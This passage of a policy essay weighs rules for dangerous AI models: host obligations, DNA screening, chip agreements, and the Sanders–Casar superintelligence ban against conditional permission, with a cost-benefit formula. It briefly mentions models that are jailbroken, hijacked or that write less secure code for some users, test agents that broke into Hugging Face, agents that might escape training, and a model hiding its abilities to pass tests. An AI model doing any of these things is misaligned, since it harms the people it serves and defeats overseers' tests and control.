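The EU's rules also cover foreign developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, even as a download. The exemptions for open-source models don't apply if the model poses systemic risk. But a foreign company with no assets in Europe may ignore a fine.

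Companies that host models are easier to regulate. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples of companies that can offer open-weight models to customers. A law could require such hosts to filter requests, monitor accounts and check identities for any model above a certain level of danger, whoever made it. A gang could still use its own hardware or a host in another country, but it would lose the cheapest and most convenient option. Without such a rule, Ferret's developer would have to install expensive safeguards while an American cloud company sold access to an equally dangerous foreign model with none.

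Congress has focused mostly on who uses Chinese models. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. But neither bill would address the use of a model such as Kimi K3 by a criminal to attack an American hospital.

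### Protection outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. In cybersecurity, the most important is faster patching, which takes staff and money. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, for fiscal year 2027, $77 million more than the year before. MeriTalk reports that the plan includes more than $60 million to fill critical jobs, a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory, and at least $5 million for automated testing and other AI-assisted security work at civilian agencies. But one adviser per state can't do much for hundreds of small hospitals. Governments could also require makers of medical equipment to supply patches for as long as hospitals normally keep the machines.

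In biology, the best-developed defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory sends a sequence to a supplier, whose software compares it with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence before filling the order. Even someone with perfect instructions from an unrestricted model would then have trouble getting the material.

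An attacker can try to evade DNA screening by splitting an order among several suppliers, choosing one that doesn't screen, or buying a benchtop DNA synthesizer. A screening law should therefore cover every supplier and the makers of these machines, and let suppliers compare suspicious orders. AI creates another gap in screening. Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). Even after its makers updated it, the software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Screening also can't stop someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample. Early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production would limit the harm in that case too.

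### What an international agreement could add

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear arms control. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that countries enforced them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A separate agreement would allow only countries that passed those checks to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that it was where its owner said. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because they couldn't train frontier models without the chips.

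Chips are hard to control. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. They also report that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in other countries. A distilled model also needs far fewer chips than the model it copies. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar sales of the most advanced chips to China, so the United States couldn't offer them in exchange for safety checks.

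A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. The United States, China and a few other countries could promise that their developers would test very capable models before publishing the weights, hold back for an agreed period the weights of models that can take over defended networks, and filter the most dangerous biology out of anything they publish. If that period were 12 months, instead of the current lag of 4 to 7 months, and half of the hospitals still vulnerable were patched every two months, fewer than 2% would remain vulnerable at the end.

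Other countries could check much of this without inspecting data centres, since they can download and test whatever a developer publishes. The British and American institutes did not need an invitation to test Kimi K3. But testing would reveal a violation only after the weights were public, so the agreement would have to rely on countries' wish to avoid being caught. Secret transfers and stolen weights would be much harder to detect.

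China has some reasons to accept such limits. Its hospitals use software with the same kinds of flaws, and an epidemic that began elsewhere could spread there. But its companies have won customers worldwide by publishing capable models quickly, and a 12-month wait would hurt them more than American developers, who keep their best models closed. American negotiators would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to some chips or the fixes found using American models.

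Countries could start by sharing test methods and warnings. In a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend comparable safety evaluations, joint incident reporting and coordinated rules for open-weight models. The report had contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. Most governments still have much to do, since few of the countries in the report had stable arrangements for overseeing training data, AI supply chains and open-source models.

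## Conditional permission compared with a ban

Under a system of testing, access conditions and withdrawal powers, developers may keep building more capable models. Some members of Congress want to forbid this, at least for the most powerful systems. But people use "ban" for several policies, and a good argument for one may not support another.

### What a ban can forbid

A ban on building stops developers from training models above a legal threshold of ability or computing power. If Ferret is above the threshold, it is never built, so nobody can steal it. A ban on release lets the developer train Ferret and use it internally, but not sell it or publish its weights. That keeps Ferret from ordinary criminals but not from a thief who gets into the developer's servers. A ban on a use leaves Ferret on sale but forbids certain uses, such as designing a pathogen. The hospital loses nothing, but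 the law works only if the police can find offenders or the threat of prison deters them.

Congress can also make any of these bans temporary. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop companies from building data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The bill would restrict infrastructure that AI needs rather than AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. According to Crowell & Moring, the ban would last until several federal safeguards were in place.

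Both pauses would end when a particular event happened rather than on a set date, so they could last indefinitely if politicians never agreed on the new law or the safeguards. A pause with an end date would expire unless Congress extended it.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on building or deploying artificial superintelligence with a pause and a licensing scheme. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

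The bill would also immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023, so the pause would probably cover every new frontier model. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). For most frontier models, the bill amounts to a temporary ban followed by conditional permission.

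The penalties are much heavier than in any of the other American bills. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that the department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. A company could also face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

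With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters, and it changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this described models already on sale. The sponsors' later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. It still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

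Accounts differ on how another clause of the bill treats biological weapons. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. Crowell & Moring lists similar abilities, such as breaking into secured systems, in the definition of superintelligence itself.

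If the clause bans only the use, Ferret stays on sale and a bioterrorist who uses it goes to prison, as he would today. If the clause bans the capacity, it could outlaw some current models. Anthropic already treats its 2026 models as able to give significant help with biological weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every test run. Better safeguards wouldn't make such a model legal, because they leave the capacity in the weights. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but developers don't yet have a reliable way to remove them from a finished model.

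Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has also proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and creating an independent safety agency.

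### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban argue first that the harm could be irreversible. Sanders compares the danger to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and no government can recall a virus once it is spreading. But a ban can also do permanent harm. If it delays the discovery of a cancer treatment by two years, some patients will die in the meantime. Casar himself hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs.

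Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress could repeal a mistaken ban, whereas people might never be able to correct a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions. This argument is convincing for dangers of that size, but much less so for an attack on a hospital's network. The hospital can usually rebuild its network, although some patients may not survive the disruption.

Even a long series of clean test results can't show that a model is safe, which gives supporters of a ban another argument. But a ban based on ability depends on the same tests. Someone has to determine whether a system outperforms people in most domains, and a model that hides its abilities would appear legal. A ban based on computing power doesn't require anyone to measure what a model can do, but it identifies dangerous models much less accurately. The 10²⁵ threshold would stop a harmless translation model of GPT-4's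 size and miss both the DNA model Evo 2 and a small model distilled from Ferret.

Rules about release also come too late to prevent theft or accidents inside the company. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

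But a law could require permission at an earlier stage than release, as nuclear licensing does, and the Sanders and Casar bill itself would require plans before development once the pause ended. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that inspectors may miss the same problems the company missed, and that nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. The incidents of 2026 are therefore a strong argument against regulating only releases, but a weaker one for choosing a ban over a permit required before training.

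The last argument is that a clear line is easier to enforce than a judgement about acceptable risk. A limit on computing power is fairly clear, but how easy it is to enforce depends on where it is set. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 of them for 90 days. Many data centres have that many chips, so inspectors would have to watch a lot of sites. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 chips for the same period, which very few companies could assemble.

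"Exceeds human cognitive performance" isn't a clear line. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to challenge the ban on those grounds. The department's rules could help by filling in the details, but the ban would then depend on the same kind of technical judgement as a system of permits.

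Sanders's office also quotes past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would halt or pause development if they couldn't make their models safe, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August. But OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, and a competitor with lower standards could have carried on. This is a good reason for a binding law, whether it bans models or sets conditions for them.

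### The case for conditional permission

Supporters of conditional permission start with the benefits. General-purpose models save programmers, scientists and office workers a great deal of time, and a ban would take some of this away. Defenders of a ban can answer that people would keep the models they already have and lose only the extra benefit of better ones. This is true of a pause on new development, so a short pause would give up much less than it first appears.

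A pause in frontier AI development forgoes more benefits each year it continues. If each year's new models would have added another $2 billion in annual benefits, the loss is $2 billion in the first year, $4 billion in the second and $20 billion in the tenth, for a total of $110 billion over ten years. A permanent ban therefore needs a much stronger justification than a pause of a few months.

Defenders also gain from capable models, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws. Such flaws would exist even if nobody built these models, and skilled criminals and intelligence services found plenty of them before the models appeared. A supporter of prohibition might say that defenders need such a model mainly because attackers will soon have one, and that fewer people would find the flaws if nobody built it. Even so, a worldwide ban would deprive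 defenders of a real benefit, and they would lose much more if only one country stopped.

The effect of an American pause would depend partly on what other countries did. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. If foreign developers kept improving their models at the same rate after an American pause, attackers could soon download models as good as the best American ones, and later better ones. A hospital in Ohio would then have to defend itself against those attackers with older American tools, unless it used foreign models.

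Supporters of a ban have two good replies, but neither is reliable enough to base a long unilateral ban on. The first is that foreign developers that rely on distillation might slow down if American frontier models stopped improving. The second is that the bill would also require the government to seek agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent other countries from building it. But Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, and no agreement with China yet limits what either country can build.

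Displacement matters less for accidents inside a laboratory. If an American company's agents might escape during training, an American pause reduces that risk immediately, whatever China does. Displacement also matters less in the first months of a pause on development than after a recall, because during a pause people could still use existing American models.

Supporters of conditional permission argue that regulators learn from real use, as the jailbreak of Fable showed. Learning this way works much better for hacking than for biology, because the first biological accident could be an epidemic.

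Regulators still have a lot to learn about existing models, and researchers could use a pause to run new laboratory trials and test safeguards more thoroughly. But they couldn't learn how a more capable model behaves until someone built it, so a long pause would eventually deprive regulators of the evidence they need to write good rules.

### A treaty that bans a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known precedent for banning a technology's harmful uses without banning the technology. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its first article forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids equipment designed to deliver them as weapons.

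The article's rule depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms, so it also covers organisms that scientists hadn't discovered or made in 1972. A laboratory can grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it can't grow tonnes of them to fill bombs. Doctors can inject small amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms.

A similar rule for AI could make it illegal to train, modify or use a model in order to make a biological weapon. Every ordinary use would remain legal, and the rule wouldn't become outdated when a new model appeared. Most people would readily accept it, since hardly anyone defends making biological weapons.

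The comparison works badly in other respects. Under the treaty, quantities can be evidence of purpose, because nobody needs tonnes of anthrax for vaccine research. One copy of Ferret can serve both a hospital and a criminal gang, so there is no suspicious quantity to look for. The danger also comes from Ferret's users rather than its developer, whose own purpose is harmless. The developer can't see its users' purposes, and a ban on hostile purposes wouldn't by itself require it to check who they are.

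The history of the Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a ban can be hard to enforce. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A country would probably need laboratories, staff and storage for a weapons programme, whereas someone misusing an open-weight model may need only a computer for the planning stage.

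A purpose ban is even harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons. Countries broadly agree that biological weapons are unacceptable, but many of them hack each other's networks, and companies pay testers to break into their own networks. The ban would have to cover only access without permission, which computer crime laws already forbid.

In biology, the United States bans hostile purposes and also regulates the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. This combination is a better model for AI than the treaty alone. An AI law based on it would ban hostile use outright and allow the dual-use tool under conditions. It could also ban the few things with hardly any peaceful justification, such as a version of Ferret trained specifically to help weapons makers.

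### Putting numbers on the choice

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much better it is than conditional permission. It does better when

Δ*p* × *H* > *B*,

where Δ*p* is the extra yearly risk of a catastrophe that the ban removes, *H* is the harm from that catastrophe and *B* is the yearly benefit that people lose because of the ban.

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.3% under conditional permission and 0.2% under a ban, where some risk remains because of foreign models and stolen weights. Suppose also that the ban costs $2 billion a year in lost benefits. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the ban prevents an expected $1 billion of harm a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), so conditional permission is better. If it would do $10 trillion of harm, the ban prevents an expected $10 billion a year and is better. The two policies are equally good if the harm would be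 $2 trillion.

The table gives the harm at which a ban breaks even for other values.

| Yearly benefit lost | Ban removes 0.01 points of risk | Ban removes 0.1 points | Ban removes 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| $2 billion | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| $20 billion | $200 trillion | $20 trillion | $2 trillion |

A harm of $10 trillion is plausible. In early 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. That estimate doesn't include the value of the lives lost.

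But stopping all frontier development would probably cost far more than $2 billion, since individual AI companies already earn many times that in a year. If such a ban cost $100 billion a year and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would break even only if the harm in question were $100 trillion, which is close to the world's yearly output. On these figures, the risk of an ordinary cyberattack, or even of an epidemic like Covid-19, wouldn't justify the ban. The case for the broadest ban therefore depends mainly on much worse dangers, such as an engineered pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19 or the loss of human control that Sanders and Casar fear.

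A narrow ban is much easier to justify. Suppose the law forbids developers to give anyone outside a registered laboratory detailed help with making the most dangerous pathogens. If that lowers the annual risk of a $1 trillion epidemic by only 0.01 percentage points, it prevents an expected $100 million of harm a year. Few people have a legitimate need for this help, so the ban might cost $50 million a year, which would make it worthwhile. A ban on all help with finding software flaws would be much harder to justify, because it would hurt a great many defenders.

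Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs well. The most important one, Δ*p*, is the difference between two small probabilities that no experiment has measured. Even its sign is uncertain, because a ban could increase the risk if it drove users to foreign models with weak safeguards or left hospitals with worse defences. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits of future models either, or how long other countries would take to overtake a country that stopped.

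Possible harms also range so widely that a single figure such as $1 trillion doesn't distinguish a likely moderate disaster from a very unlikely one that kills billions. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they insure a house, which makes a ban more attractive than the expected loss alone would. But if someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability justifies any sacrifice. The calculation then can't distinguish a sensible ban from an absurd one, and people have to argue instead about whether the ban would reduce the risk.

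New laboratory trials and a record of near misses could reduce some of the uncertainty. Until then, the formula is more useful for finding what people disagree about than for settling the dispute. For example, two people who expect a catastrophe to cost $10 trillion may still disagree about a ban because one thinks China would stop too and the other doesn't.

### When approval becomes a ban

A law that requires approval can still allow almost nothing, most clearly when no developer can meet the standard for approval, such as proof that a model gives no one any help with a biological weapon. If the department in the Sanders and Casar bill adopted that standard, the bill's pause would in effect continue after it had formally ended.

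Delay can have the same effect as a ban. If the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, a president who neglects to hire people prolongs it, whatever his views on AI. Once the department is staffed, a nine-month review would probably end after open-weight models had caught up with a cyber model like Ferret. The developer could then sell Ferret legally, but it would have lost much of its value to defenders.

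Uncertainty about approval can also stop developers from applying. Suppose a company must spend $1 billion to train a model and expects to earn $1.5 billion from it if the regulator approves. If the chance of approval is 60%, the expected income is only $900 million, so a company that cares about profit won't train the model. It needs at least a two-in-three chance of approval. Even a regulator that approved 60% of applications could therefore soon receive none. Clear criteria would help because a company that knew it met them could be much more confident of approval.

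A ban can likewise turn into a permit system if the government grants enough exemptions. If Congress banned models like Ferret but let the department exempt any company with good safeguards, developers would face much the same process as under a licence. They would have fewer rights, though, if the department didn't have to give reasons or meet a deadline.

If legislators believe that no model above a certain level is acceptable, they should say so in the law, so that voters and courts can judge the decision. If they want conditional permission, they should make the regulator describe, before anyone applies, at least one version of a capable model that it would approve. If the regulator can't do this, the approval process is a ban. For Ferret, the approved version might be one that finds software flaws only for vetted defenders.
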